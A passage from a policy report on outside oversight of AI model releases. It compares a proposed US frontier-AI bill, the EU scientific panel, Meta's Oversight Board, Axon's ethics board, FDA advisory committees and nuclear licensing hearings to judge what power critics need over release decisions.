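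The Commerce Department would license these organisations, so a developer could choose its reviewer only from a list it didn't control. WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026) reports that the commerce secretary could also suspend or restrict a company's AI development over an "imminent catastrophic risk", with civil or criminal penalties for disobeying. This would give the government explicit power to do what it did to Fable 5 through export controls. Amuse on X notes that companies could seek administrative review of an emergency order and, within limits, go to court. The published descriptions don't mention a similar right for people who think the secretary should have acted and didn't.

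In mid-September the bill was before the House Energy and Commerce Committee. Obernolte hoped for a hearing in November and said the bill could become part of a larger package ready for a floor vote in December (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). If Congress doesn't pass it before the newly elected members take office in January, its sponsors will have to reintroduce it. Democrats won both chambers in November, partly because of voters' concerns about AI and data centres, so a new version might be stricter.

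If passed, the bill would also replace the frontier safety laws of California, New York and Illinois with federal rules, according to the office of Lori Trahan, the bill's leading Democratic cosponsor. That could end Illinois's audit requirement before the first audit takes place.

### Delay, lawsuits and independence

The main objection to legal standing is that people would use it to delay models and tie developers up in court. A company that builds on a model may also compete with its developer, and could file a complaint to slow that developer down. The losing side could also appeal each formal decision. Amuse on X worries about a shortage of assessors as well, and compares the FRONTIER Act to a bridge-inspection system in which only three firms qualify to inspect and each appointment takes nine months. Such a shortage could block new bridges as effectively as a ban. Small developers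 would suffer most from a similar wait because they have less money to get through it. However, the bill would spare them the most demanding assessments and require a federal watchdog to report every year on the supply of assessors.

These laws are too new to show how much litigation they will cause, and decades of hearings over nuclear reactors will be a better guide. But the strength of this objection depends heavily on what challengers can do. A right to stop any release by filing a form would invite abuse. A European complaint doesn't stop a release, and a scientist can't issue an alert without persuading 30 colleagues. If anything, the EU has avoided delay by giving critics so little power over when models are released. It could require the AI Office to publish its reasons for closing an alert, with sensitive details removed, without delaying any release.

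However, a law can make critics more independent of a developer than any contract with that developer can. METR works at Anthropic by invitation, whereas OpenAI didn't choose the members of the scientific panel and can't dismiss them, shorten their terms or edit an alert. A law also makes it easier to meet Rid's requirement that decision-makers should not be able to drop a procedure when it becomes inconvenient, because a developer would have to persuade legislators to change the law.

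The panel still depends on the Commission, which appoints its members, decides whether to renew them and controls their access to documents. The Commission pays them for tasks that the AI Office requests, so members who prepare an alert on their own initiative apparently do so unpaid. The Commission also faces political pressure. Soares reported that Trump accused the EU of "robbing" American companies after the Commission announced an €890 million fine against Google under a different law. An official who expects a trade dispute could be tempted to close an alert about an American model, and without published reasons nobody outside could tell. This is a smaller problem than letting the developer choose its own critics, because the Commission doesn't earn money from the release. Still, the panel's independence is more secure when it states an objection than when it needs somebody to act on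 one.

### The European rights in five facts

| Question | The scientific panel | Companies building on a model |
|---|---|---|
| Who appoints and pays them? | The Commission appoints the members and pays them for tasks the AI Office requests. | Nobody. They complain at their own expense. |
| What can they see? | Public information and their own tests. A few members may see a developer's documents if the AI Office agrees. | The model they use and the information its developer owes them. |
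| What may they publish? | The secretariat publishes the panel's opinions, without trade secrets or other protected information. Members must keep confidential material secret. | The complaint procedure gives them no right to publish a developer's confidential information. |
| What must the developer do when they object? | Nothing, unless the Commission uses its powers. | Nothing, unless the Commission uses its powers. |
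| What has changed as a result? | The panel added questions to the Commission's requests to OpenAI and Anthropic. No release is known to have changed. | No complaint has become public, and no release is known to have changed. |

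## Boards that companies set up to judge them: Meta and Axon

The scientists on the EU's panel can warn the European Commission about a model, but they need the Commission to act. Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, has given outsiders more power over one kind of decision. Its Oversight Board can order the company to restore or remove a post, and Meta has promised to obey. Axon, which makes Tasers and body cameras for police forces, had an outside board that reviewed products before launch. Reviewing a product before launch is much closer to deciding whether to release a model than ruling on a post is, but Axon's board could only give advice.

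Both companies set up their boards voluntarily. Both later announced a major change that their board had either opposed or not been asked about.

### How a case reaches Meta's board

Meta announced the Oversight Board in 2018, after scandals over privacy and hate speech, and the board chose its first cases in October 2020. Meta funds it through an irrevocable trust. According to *From Bold Experiment to Essential Institution*, the board's report on its first five years, Meta cannot take back money it has already committed if it dislikes a decision. The trust also owns the company that employs the board's staff, so they don't work for Meta.

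Under the board's charter, Meta picked the first co-chairs, then chose the other original members with them. A committee of the board now selects new members, and the trustees formally appoint them. Members serve fixed terms. According to Meta's *Oversight Board Facts*, Meta can't dismiss them, and its employees, their spouses and former employees can't join. The board had 20 members in July (Oversight Board, 2026). Meta therefore had a large say in choosing the first members but has much less in choosing their replacements, whereas Anthropic and OpenAI choose each of their evaluators.

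If Meta removes a user's post and rejects her appeal, she can take the case to the Oversight Board. Meta can also refer difficult cases itself. The board accepts only a tiny fraction of the millions of requests it receives. It prefers cases that could affect many users, matter to public debate or raise important questions about Meta's policies, according to its *How We Are Governed*.

If the board takes her case, it puts questions to Meta, invites public comments and publishes a decision with reasons. This can take months, although the board can decide an urgent case within 30 days. Sometimes Meta reverses its decision on a post once the board has selected the case. The Oversight Board's *Case Decisions and Policy Advisory Opinions* explains that the board then publishes a short "summary" decision. These cases are unusually clear examples of the influence Pettit attributes to an editor, because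 the company corrects itself before anyone has ruled against it. Outsiders cannot see such corrections when OpenAI's staff make them while preparing for a question from their safety committee.

The board's ruling on the post is binding. The board can also recommend that Meta change the rule that led to the removal. Meta has 60 days to respond publicly and may refuse the recommendation. On the scale of standing, the board is at level 5 for the post and level 2 for the rule. A user whose case the board accepts is at level 4, an appeal to a body that decides.

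Even the board's binding rulings depend on Meta's promise to obey them. *The Meta Oversight Board and the Empty Promise of Legitimacy*, a law-review article, points out that the board has no formal legal authority and that its rulings "technically bind no one". According to the board, Meta has kept its promise.

### A ruling that changed a rule

During the 2022 "Woman, Life, Freedom" protests, Iranians used the slogan "marg bar Khamenei" against Ayatollah Ali Khamenei, then the country's supreme leader. The slogan can be translated as "death to Khamenei", and Meta treated it as a threat. In a case about a removed post, the board argued that protesters were using the phrase as political rhetoric, to mean "down with Khamenei".

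The board could order Meta to restore only the post in the case. For everyone else who had used the slogan, the outcome depended on how Meta responded to the board's recommendation. Meta agreed with the board's analysis in the context of the protests and began to allow the phrase. The board then found that Instagram posts containing it rose by 29% across the same pages, groups and accounts. A before-and-after comparison can't separate the effect of the new rule from that of the course of the protests, but some increase would be expected once Meta stopped removing the posts. Meta has since begun a wider review of how it treats figurative calls for death.

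The board had a similar effect on Meta's treatment of the Arabic word "shaheed", loosely translated as "martyr". Meta disclosed that it removed more content for this word than for any other. It had treated any use of the word near the name of a person it listed as dangerous as praise for that person. The board objected in 2024 that the word has many other uses, and Meta adopted most of its recommendations. Widely viewed posts containing the word then became 19.5% more common, by the board's own measurement.

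Neither board could impose the change that mattered most, but each had a specific example, a public argument and a company obliged to reply. The two cases support a right to a written answer more strongly than anything known so far about evaluators at AI developers.

However, the board can't object to what it doesn't know about. Meta's cross-check programme gave posts by prominent users extra review before removal, which left some harmful posts up for days. The board investigated the programme and made 32 recommendations only after a whistleblower had made it public. Meta later reported that it was completing most cross-check reviews far faster. Meta has also declined to publish data that the board wanted on how accurately it enforces its policy on violence and incitement. The board concedes that it "never gets as much access or influence as it would like".

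### Who counted the recommendations

By July 2026 the Oversight Board had issued more than 200 decisions and more than 300 recommendations. In *What AI Companies Can Learn from the Oversight Board*, Yoshino and Lemos (2026) write that Meta had adopted roughly 75% of the recommendations "either whole or in part". Both are members of the board, and the figure comes from the board's own count.

The board has described nearly the same figure in different ways. Its five-year report says that Meta "has implemented 75%" of the recommendations, while the Oversight Board's *2024 Annual Report* (2025) counts "implementation or progress" on 74%. Partial adoption and work in progress are real achievements, but a reader of the five-year report would assume that Meta had fully adopted 75% of the recommendations.

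The board requires proof before it counts a recommendation as implemented, which is a stronger check than METR and Redwood had on OpenAI's patches. But Meta supplies the proof, and the board has an interest in reporting that many of its recommendations were implemented.

According to Meta's own *H2 2025 Report on the Oversight Board* (Turner, 2026), the company had responded to 326 recommendations by the end of 2025. The appendix, which covers progress in the second half of that year, lists 73 recommendations on policy and enforcement. Meta classed 13 of these as complete, 47 as in progress, and most of the rest as long-term work. The appendix seems to leave out recommendations that Meta had dealt with earlier, so its figures don't contradict the board's. They also suggest that much of what is counted as "progress" can be unfinished work.

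Neither count weights recommendations by importance. Giving users a clearer notice counts as much as ending a rule that silenced political speech, so a company could reach 75% by accepting the least demanding ones. A developer that published how many of its evaluators' recommendations it had adopted would create the same problem unless it also published the recommendations.

### January 2025

Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, announced in January 2025 that the company would end its fact-checking programme in the United States and allow more speech about subjects such as immigration and gender. Meta dropped rules against calling gay people mentally ill or calling women household objects. It also stopped searching proactively for less severe violations, according to The Star's *Meta’s oversight board rebukes company over policy overhaul* (2025).

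Zuckerberg thought the old system had produced too many mistakes and too much censorship, and the board had often made the same complaint about particular rules. But Meta made these changes without the board's input. Engadget's *The Oversight Board will weigh in on Meta’s new hate speech policies* notes that Zuckerberg had once justified the board by saying Facebook should not make so many important decisions about speech and safety on its own.

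The board had to address the new policy through individual cases. In April 2025 it published a group of decisions with 17 recommendations related to the changes. The A.V. Club's *Meta's Oversight Board sounds pretty blindsided by Zuckerberg's fact-check ending decree* reports that the board criticised Meta for announcing the changes "hastily, in a departure from regular procedure", and for not publicly describing any earlier review of their effect on human rights. The board regained some influence later that year, when it agreed to advise on extending Community Notes, the user-written replacement for fact-checks, to other countries. By then Meta had already replaced the fact-checkers in the United States.

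Meta consistently kept its promises to obey the board's rulings on posts and to answer its recommendations, but neither promise required it to consult the board before rewriting its rules. The board's good record therefore comes mostly from decisions that mattered little to Meta's business. Restoring a post has almost no effect on the company, while a new approach to moderation affects its costs, its users and its relations with the president. A release decision is much more like a change in moderation policy than a ruling on a single post.

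Meta also controls whether the board can keep operating. In April 2026 Platformer's *Meta has discussed ending funding to the Oversight Board* reported, citing unnamed sources, that Meta had cut the board's funding significantly, planned further cuts for 2027 and 2028, and might stop paying after that. In May the board announced another $13 million to keep it running through 2028. CNA's *Meta commits $13 million in additional funding for oversight board until 2028* reported that in 2024 Meta had committed at least $30 million a year. If the new money has to cover most of 2028, the board will have much less to spend than before. An irrevocable trust keeps a company from punishing its critics by taking back money it has already given, but they still have to ask the company for more when the trust runs low.

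### The board's advice to AI companies

Members of the board have repeatedly urged AI companies to accept similar oversight. Carozza and Nossel made an early version of the argument in *What AI Companies Can Learn From Social Media’s Tribulations* (2025). Nossel's *Claude’s Constitution Needs a Bill of Rights and Oversight* (January 2026) criticises the lack of outside oversight of Claude's constitution. On 1 October 2026 the Oversight Board addressed AI builders directly in an open letter, *Yes, AI Requires Independent Oversight, But We Have To Design It Right*.

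Yoshino and Lemos give the most useful list of requirements for an oversight body created by an AI company. Its members would come from around the world, serve fixed terms and be removable only for cause. It would have irrevocable funding and judge the company by standards that the company can't change when they become inconvenient. It would publish its decisions with reasons. Some decisions would be binding and others advisory, and the company would have to respond publicly to both. Yoshino and Lemos praise Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust as innovative but object that it works in "near-total opacity", that its trustees serve one-year terms, and that shareholders have little-understood powers to override it.

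Meta's Oversight Board has an interest in the outcome because it depends on Meta, which is reducing its funding, and AI companies could become new clients. The board had taken steps that would let it work for other companies, but Meta had so far declined to go ahead, according to GigaLaw's *Meta's Oversight Board Considering Changes Based on AI*. In July the board tested ten AI models and reported that they were less willing to support criticism of governments that restrict speech. Engadget's *The Oversight Board says leading AI models might be restricting free expression* noted that no other company had publicly shown interest in working with the board, and that it had no formal way to influence the companies whose models it had tested.

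Most of the advice can be judged on its merits despite this interest. The funding proposal is the weakest part, because the board already has irrevocable funding and may still run out of money. A developer would also need to commit to a renewal date and a minimum budget well before the existing funding ended, or let someone else raise the money.

The larger difficulty is that a ruling on a model would have to come before the launch to do much good, while Meta's board usually acts after a post has gone up or come down. In the imagined dispute over a model that can attack hospital software, the developer had tested its filters only in English and wanted to release the model in ten days. Even the board's urgent procedure allows 30 days. The developer would also lose revenue by waiting, so it would have far more reason to resist than Meta has over one post.

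The members would also need different evidence. To judge a disputed post, they can read it and ask people who know the country what it means. Reading the model's answers wouldn't reveal the gap in the filters, so they would need evaluators such as METR to investigate. Meta's board uses human rights law as its standard, which has well-developed tests for restricting speech but doesn't specify how large a chance of a hospital attack is acceptable.

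The people at risk would not bring the case either, because the hospital's patients don't know that the model exists, whereas a user knows that Meta has removed her post. Someone else would have to be able to raise the problem for them, or the body would have to choose its own cases.

Yoshino and Lemos accept that content moderation differs from AI governance, but they think the same principles for restraining private power apply to both. That seems right for the duty to respond. Anthropic could promise now to answer each of METR's recommendations publicly within a fixed time, and readers could then see which ones it refused and why. The power to make binding decisions is harder to carry over to AI releases. Meta could give its board that power at little risk by limiting it to single posts, but no part of a release decision is equally harmless to hand over.

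### Axon's face recognition decision

Axon's board dealt with products at an early stage. The company set it up in 2018 to advise on AI and other policing technology. Its members included academics, technologists, civil liberties advocates and people with experience in policing. They couldn't veto a product, but they could publish their advice.

In its first report, in June 2019, Axon's board advised the company not to put face recognition on body cameras. An officer whose camera wrongly matched a passer-by with a wanted person might stop, search or even shoot someone innocent. The board found that the technology wasn't reliable enough to justify this risk, particularly because it worked less well for some groups than for others. The board also wanted evidence of real benefits before anyone used the technology, and thought the communities concerned should have a say.

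Axon accepted the advice and announced that it would not sell face matching on its body cameras for the time being. This is one of the few known cases in which outside critics persuaded a company to hold back a product before launch. Axon was not yet selling such a product, so it had no customers to disappoint or revenue to give up. The technology's weaknesses were also well known, and selling it could have damaged Axon's reputation. Some managers may already have agreed with the board, but its published recommendation made it harder for them to reverse the decision quietly.

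The decision lasted about six years. In December 2025 the Associated Press reported that police in Edmonton, Canada, were testing Axon body cameras that compared faces with a watch list of about 7,000 people. Axon called the trial research and considered the technology much improved. That may well be true, and a board should be willing to change its advice when the facts change, but the 2019 board was no longer there to examine the new evidence. Barry Friedman, a law professor who had led the board, worried that Axon was going ahead without enough testing, expert scrutiny or public debate.

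### The drone dispute of 2022

The 2019 board had broken up over a different product. In spring 2022 Axon asked it about a small pilot of drones armed with Tasers. Police would use a drone only where an officer might otherwise fire a gun, so the drones could have saved lives. The members took the proposal seriously but voted 8 to 4 to recommend against the pilot. They knew Axon might proceed anyway, so they also worked on the conditions it should meet, and they had begun preparing a public report.

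On 24 May a gunman killed 19 children and two teachers at a school in Uvalde, Texas. On 2 June Axon announced that it was developing Taser drones to stop mass shootings, and proposed placing them in schools. The plan went well beyond the pilot and involved surveillance inside schools. The board had not had a chance to examine it, and members had asked Axon before the announcement to hold back.

The board published its objection the same day. On 5 June Axon said it was pausing the project to consult more widely and that it regretted some members were leaving. Nine members, most of the board, published their resignation the next day. They wrote that they had lost faith in Axon as a partner and that it had ignored its commitment to consult them.

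Axon's managers had known about the 8 to 4 vote for weeks when they announced a more ambitious version of the same idea. They paused only after the objection became public and they knew that members were resigning.

The resignations probably made the pause more likely. When members of an ethics board resign together, even people who haven't followed the argument about drones can see that something has gone wrong. But Axon also faced strong criticism from outside the board during those three days, partly because of the members' public objection. The company attributed the pause to the feedback it had received and didn't say how much each part mattered. Because everything happened within a few days, the effect of the resignations can't be separated from that of the publicity.

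Axon also gave up little by pausing. The school drone was a concept, not a finished product, and the company didn't promise to abandon it. A developer with a trained model and customers waiting would give up much more by pausing.

### Resignation can be used only once

Outsiders have also tried to use the threat of resignation to influence a company. In July 2020, before Meta's board had heard a case, advocacy groups urged its American members to resign unless Meta gave them power to act on voter suppression and climate denial, according to Accountable Tech's *Advocacy Groups Release Open Letter Urging Facebook Oversight Board Members* (2020). After the changes of January 2025, a coalition of more than 250 advocates, fact-checkers and others asked the whole board to resign. They argued that Meta had "abandoned any pretense of oversight", according to Engadget's *Civil society groups urge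 Meta’s Oversight Board to resign in protest*, but the members stayed, as they had in 2020.

They had a reasonable case for staying. Users whose posts Meta had wrongly removed still needed someone who could order their return, and a board that had resigned could not have issued the 17 recommendations. But staying also meant that Meta could continue to point to an independent board after ignoring it on the biggest moderation decision in years. The experiments in which an expert label alone made moderation seem more legitimate suggest that a company benefits from being able to do this.

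Axon's members instead resigned and lost their chance to influence the next product. The company has since taken advice from a different council. Resignation also works only if the company needs its critics' reputations and the public learns why they left. If a member leaves quietly, or a confidentiality agreement prevents an explanation, the company can simply replace them. In 2019, Google dissolved its external AI advisory council little more than a week after announcing it, following employees' protests over its membership, so the council's influence was never tested.

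The threat to resign may therefore be more useful than resigning, provided the company believes it. METR could threaten to stop working with Anthropic if the company redacted an important finding without good reason. If METR left, Anthropic would lose much of the credibility it gained by inviting METR in, but METR would lose access that no other evaluator has, just when it had found something worrying. A right to publish the disagreement and stay would be better for both METR and the public. Some members of an American drug advisory committee resigned in 2021 after regulators approved a drug against the committee's advice, although that committee, unlike Axon's board, had a formal place in the decision.

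### The two boards in five facts

| Question | Meta's Oversight Board | Axon's AI ethics board, 2018–2022 |
|---|---|---|
| Who appointed and paid it? | Meta helped choose the first members. A committee of the board now selects new ones. Meta pays through an irrevocable trust. | Axon set it up and supported it. |
| What could it see? | The disputed posts, and what Meta supplies in answer to its questions. | Products in development that Axon brought to it. |
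| What could it publish? | Its decisions, reasons and recommendations. | Its advice and its objections. |
| What did the company have to do when it objected? | Restore or remove the post, and answer recommendations within 60 days. It need not adopt them. | Nothing binding. Axon had undertaken to consult the board. |
| What changed as a result? | Meta changed rules on the Iranian slogan, "shaheed" and cross-check. The board had no part in the changes of January 2025. | Axon kept face recognition off its body cameras for about six years. It paused the school drone after the public objection and the resignations. |

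## Drug approval and nuclear licensing, where outsiders are formally heard

Axon could announce a product its ethics board had never examined because nobody else had to approve the plan. In the United States, a drug company needs approval from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) to sell a new medicine, and an electricity company needs a licence from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) to run a reactor. Both agencies have heard outsiders for decades. The FDA asks panels of experts for advice it does not have to follow, while the NRC has to give some opponents of a reactor a hearing before judges who can refuse the licence.

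### How a drug advisory committee works

The FDA decides whether a drug goes before an advisory committee. Because the meetings take a lot of work, it tends to reserve them for cases where there is substantial uncertainty or disagreement about the data (Federation of American Scientists, *FDA Staff and Leadership Disagreements and the Role of the AdComm*). Permanent members generally serve for several years, and temporary members join particular meetings for their expertise (Chaudhry, Zhang and colleagues, 2024, *Temporary FDA Advisory Committee Members, Recommendations, and Agency Actions, 2017-2021*). Most members are doctors or scientists from outside the agency, and some represent patients, consumers or industry.

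Before the meeting, the company and the FDA's reviewers set out the evidence in briefing documents, which the FDA normally publishes. Both then present their case at the meeting, and members of the public can often speak. The law requires the meetings to be open, with rare exceptions, so people can see trial results that might otherwise stay confidential. The committee usually votes on questions that the FDA has written, such as whether a drug's benefits outweigh its risks. Members vote at the same time, so nobody can see a colleague's vote before casting their own. They then explain their votes.

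The committee's vote doesn't bind the FDA, whose officials can approve a drug that every member opposed. This puts a committee at about level 1 on the scale of standing. Because its meetings are public, though, it is much harder to ignore quietly than an evaluator whose report the developer can redact.

### How often the FDA follows the vote

*Association Between Food and Drug Administration Advisory Committee Recommendations and Agency Actions* (Zhang, Schwartz and Ross, 2019) examined 376 meetings from 2008 to 2015 at which committees voted on drugs or other medical products. The FDA went against the committee in 22% of cases (RAPS, *When FDA and Advisory Committees Disagree*). It was stricter than the committee after 23% of favourable votes and more lenient after 19% of unfavourable ones (MedCity News, *FDA often goes against advisory committee recommendations when votes are divided*,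 2019). The FDA was stricter in three-quarters of the disagreements, mostly because committees vote yes far more often than no.

Daval, Teng and colleagues (2023), in *Association of Advisory Committee Votes With US Food and Drug Administration Decision-Making*, studied 409 meetings of drug committees from 2010 to 2021. They could compare 298 votes with what the FDA had done by 30 November 2022, and found agreement in 262 cases, or 88%. For new drugs, the result depends heavily on how long one waits:

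| Committee's vote on a new drug | FDA in agreement after one year | FDA in agreement by 30 November 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| For approval | 127 of 149 (85%) | 142 of 147 (97%) |
| Against approval | 58 of 66 (88%) | 40 of 60 (67%) |

The last column leaves out eight votes that a committee later replaced with a second vote. By then the FDA had approved a third of the drugs that committees had voted against. Among the drugs it approved, the median wait was 74 days after a favourable vote and 700 days after an unfavourable one.

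New evidence may have justified many of the late approvals, but the FDA seldom asked the committee to review it. The committee voted again on only eight drugs, and for six it switched from opposing approval to supporting it. Similarly, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 without asking Apollo Research to test the final version.

The FDA also consults its committees less often than it used to. Daval and colleagues counted 50 meetings in 2012 and 18 in 2021. They cite an earlier study in which the share of new drugs reviewed by a committee before approval fell from over half in 2010 to 6% in 2021. The agency may be saving the committees for harder cases, or it may want less outside advice. Either way, the 88% covers only the questions the agency chose to ask.

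### Why agreement is weak evidence of influence

Suppose the FDA's reviewers have already concluded that a drug works. The committee reads the same trial results and votes yes, and the FDA approves the drug. Both studies would count this as agreement, although the FDA would have made the same decision without the meeting.

Daval and colleagues offer three explanations for the high rate of agreement: the committees persuade the FDA, they correctly predict its decision, or the FDA organises the meetings to favour the decision it wants. The last is hard to rule out, because the agency decides which drugs to refer and how to word the questions. For example, it asked a committee whether to delay approval of the cancer drug selinexor until the results of a trial were available. The committee voted 8 to 5 for delay, but the FDA approved the drug without waiting.

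Disagreements between officials and the committee are somewhat more informative. Zhang and colleagues found that disagreement was related to how united the committee was. Officials may take a near-unanimous warning more seriously than a close vote. But a close vote also suggests that the evidence is ambiguous, so officials might well have reached a different view on their own. Neither members' conflicts of interest nor press attention predicted disagreement, according to BioWorld's *FDA to advisory committees*.

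To measure influence, a researcher would need to know what the officials intended before the meeting and whether they changed their minds. The same information is missing for OpenAI's safety committee and the shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra.

### Aducanumab

The best-known disagreement concerned aducanumab, an Alzheimer's drug that Biogen sold as Aduhelm. It removes amyloid, a protein that builds up in patients' brains. Biogen stopped two large trials in 2019 because an early analysis suggested they would fail. When more data came in, one trial appeared to show that a high dose slowed patients' decline, but the other did not.

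The committee met in November 2020. Biogen and the FDA had prepared a joint briefing document that was largely favourable to the drug, although one of the agency's own statisticians dissented. The central question was whether the more successful trial could serve as the primary evidence that the drug worked. Ten members voted no, one was uncertain and nobody voted yes. The vote shows that a committee can resist the agency's framing, even if the agency arranged the meeting to get support for approval.

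In June 2021 the FDA approved the drug anyway, through accelerated approval, which lets a company sell a drug on indirect evidence of benefit while it runs another trial. The indirect evidence was the reduction in amyloid, and the FDA had not asked the committee to vote on whether that was sufficient. The FDA rarely approves a drug after a negative committee vote. Pink Sheet's *Advisory Committee Disagreement With US FDA On Approval Decisions An Increasingly Rare* reports a study by a consultancy, 3D Communications, that found only six such approvals from 2017 to 2022.

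Three members of the committee resigned and, as at Axon, this drew attention to advice that the decision-maker had rejected. The FDA narrowed the drug's recommended use within weeks, after wide criticism, but did not withdraw its approval. One of the three, Aaron Kesselheim, later worked on the study by Daval and colleagues, so he had a personal connection with the study's subject, though its counts come from public records.

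The drug failed commercially. In 2022 Medicare, the public insurer for older Americans, limited coverage to patients in clinical trials. In January 2024 Biogen announced that it would stop selling the drug and end the trial meant to confirm its benefit, saying it was shifting resources to other treatments.

Medicare assessed the evidence itself, so nobody can say how much the committee's vote contributed. But doctors and insurers could read the members' reasons and make their own decisions about a drug the FDA had already approved. An evaluator that publicly opposed a model's release could influence business customers similarly. Its opposition would do less for bystanders, who can't protect themselves by declining to buy the model.

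### Who gets a hearing about a reactor

The Atomic Energy Act gives "any person whose interest may be affected" by a reactor licence the right to request a hearing. Requesters must show legal standing, meaning a personal stake in the outcome. For a new reactor, the NRC ordinarily presumes that people who live within about 50 miles have standing.

The objector also needs at least one admissible "contention", a specific objection to the application. It must concern something that matters to the licence and show a genuine dispute about the law or the facts, as the D.C. Circuit's *Beyond Nuclear v. NRC* (2024) explains. A resident who writes that nuclear power is dangerous would fail this test, but she might pass by arguing, with an engineer's support, that the company's flood calculations had left out an upstream dam.

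An Atomic Safety and Licensing Board, an independent panel with legal and technical expertise, decides whether to admit the contention. If it does, the resident becomes a party to the case, so she can submit evidence and appeal the ruling. That puts her at level 4 on the scale, since she can take her objection to a body that decides.

Many objectors never get that far. When the company Holtec applied to store spent nuclear fuel in New Mexico, environmental groups and a local company submitted numerous contentions, and the board rejected them all. In a case about a possible reactor site in Illinois, a board agreed to hear a contention about clean energy alternatives from Public Citizen's coalition, but refused to hear others about radioactive waste, safety and security, which worried the coalition most. Public Citizen was pleased with the first decision but "dismayed" by the second.

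The NRC's refusal to admit an objector as a party has become more serious since June 2025, when the Supreme Court ruled six to three that only people admitted as parties can challenge an NRC licence in court (Mondaq, *U.S. Supreme Court Decides Nuclear Regulatory Commission Procedural Issue*). An objector who is refused can at most ask a court to review that refusal (Mondaq, *Supreme Court Rules Texas Lacks Standing To Challenge Nuclear Regulatory Commission*). The dissenting judges thought that taking part in the NRC's public comment process should have been enough to allow a challenge to the licence.

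### The Byron plant

In January 1984 a licensing board refused an operating licence for Commonwealth Edison's nearly finished Byron nuclear plant in Illinois. The Rockford League of Women Voters and two allied local groups had objected to the licence. The appeal decision, which Fitzgerald (1985) sent to the NRC's commissioners in *Review of ALAB-793 (In the Matter of Commonwealth Edison Company)*, recounts the case.

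The dispute was about the people who had checked the construction work. In 1982 NRC inspectors found faults in how Commonwealth Edison's contractors tested and certified their own quality inspectors. The NRC inspectors found no serious construction defects, but an unqualified quality inspector could have missed some.

Commonwealth Edison responded with a reinspection programme. Properly certified inspectors repeated the inspections that a sample of the original inspectors had done in their first 90 days, wherever the work could still be reached. An original inspector passed if the new inspector agreed with him on at least 95% of objective matters, such as dimensions, and 90% of judgements about the appearance of welds. If he failed, his next 90 days of inspections were also repeated, and if he failed again, so were all his remaining inspections in that area.

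The board had only preliminary results when it refused the licence. It held that Commonwealth Edison had "failed in its responsibility" to make sure its contractors did their quality checks properly. It was most concerned about the electrical and piping contractors, because nobody was going to reinspect all their work.

Commonwealth Edison appealed. The appeal board agreed that the licensing board could not have granted the licence while it had real doubts about the inspectors, but thought the licensing board should have waited for the final results, which arrived in February. The appeal board ordered another hearing and told the licensing board to find out whether the company had properly dealt with any defects the programme had uncovered.

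According to the evidence at that hearing, every sampled inspector met the standard for objective matters. Five failed the first check on welds, and one of them, who worked for a testing company, also failed the second. The reinspectors then checked the rest of his accessible work and all of that company's other weld inspectors, who passed. Engineers from Sargent & Lundy, the firm that had designed the plant, concluded that none of the defects affected safety, though Commonwealth Edison repaired some of them anyway. The engineers had a stake in that conclusion, but the objectors could challenge their evidence in the hearing.

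On 16 October the board reversed its decision and authorised the licence. The objectors had asked it to consider new evidence from a separate design review, but it refused, according to the NRC's *Memorandum and Order Denying Intervenors' Motion to Reopen the Record* (1984). The NRC licensed the company to load fuel on 31 October, and the appeal board upheld the decision in December.

The objectors failed to stop the plant from opening, but Commonwealth Edison had to wait nine months for the board's approval and prove in public that its inspectors had been competent. The NRC's inspectors deserve some of the credit, because they found the problem and their findings led to the reinspection programme before the board ruled. The hearing added a decision-maker who would not accept the programme until somebody had tested its results.

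### What the right to object costs

Nobody seems to have published a full count of how often objectors to nuclear licences have won conditions, delays or refusals. Byron is good evidence of what a hearing can do, but it doesn't show how typical that result was. In another case, at the Oyster Creek plant in New Jersey, a board admitted one of several contentions, about corrosion in a safety structure, and the NRC still renewed the licence.

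The argument that public participation causes delay is decades old. The Environmental Law Reporter (1981) warned that two court rulings in favour of fuller participation would worsen a licensing "logjam". One ruling came in a case brought by people living near Three Mile Island, the site of a serious accident in 1979, who wanted a hearing before the operator could release radioactive gas.

The NRC has since made much the same complaint. In March 2026 it proposed faster hearings in *Streamlining Contested Adjudications in Licensing Proceedings* (2026). It said hearings sometimes ran far beyond its non-binding milestones, and that it had often granted extensions for ordinary reasons, such as lawyers' work on other cases. It also complained that representatives without legal training filed arguments a board couldn't consider. The law firm Orrick thought the proposal looked like a meaningful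 improvement, but said in *NRC Proposes to Streamline Contested Hearings in Licensing Proceedings* (2026) that the results would depend on how the NRC carried it out.

The NRC estimated that its proposals would save the public, the industry and the government a total of $51.7 million over five years. That is about $10 million a year, a small amount for an industry in which one reactor can cost billions. Losses at particular plants may be much larger than this average, since an owner earns nothing from a finished reactor that stands idle.

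The NRC's own procedures also cause delay. The Nuclear Innovation Alliance's *Advancing Regulatory Efficiency* (2025) traced many of the longest delays to procedures the agency controls, such as the format of hearings and the rules for admitting contentions. The alliance wants faster licensing, so it had no obvious reason to excuse the objectors. If the report is right, the NRC can save time without taking away anyone's right to object.

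The law requires a "mandatory" hearing for a reactor licence even if nobody has raised a concern. These hearings add four to seven months and rarely affect the outcome, according to Hogan Lovells' *INL issues second report recommending improvements to nuclear licensing*, which summarises work by a national laboratory. This is a strong argument against holding uncontested hearings, but it provides little evidence about the value of contested ones. In June 2026 the NRC moved mandatory hearings to the start of its reviews, except in contested cases, according to the American Nuclear Society's *NRC making changes to mandatory hearings timeline* (2026).

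The NRC published its final rule on contested hearings in November. It expects to finish most hearings within about 11 to 13.5 months and the simplest in under six, according to the National Law Review's *Navigating Nuclear* (2026). The rule leaves the test for standing unchanged. After public comments, the NRC also dropped a plan to stop non-lawyers from representing groups, so outsiders had some success defending their access.

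Hearings will now begin soon after a board admits a contention, rather than after the NRC's staff finish their technical review. The Vanguard USA's *NRC sets six-month limit for some contested hearings* (2026) quotes the agency's general counsel as saying that a contested hearing "will never be the long pole in the tent", meaning the step that takes longest. The drawback is that objectors may have to argue before seeing the staff's full analysis, and objections raised after a set date face a stricter test. At Byron, the evidence that settled the case arrived after the board's first decision.

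### What carries over to AI

A public body decides whether to approve a drug or a reactor. It applies a legal standard that the company didn't write, and the company has to submit its evidence before it can go ahead. For most model releases, the developer makes the decision, writes the standard and judges its own evidence. An FDA-style advisory committee inside OpenAI would be weaker than the FDA's own because it would advise the company that profits from the release. The US government's review of models does have a public decision-maker, but participation is voluntary and the standard is secret.

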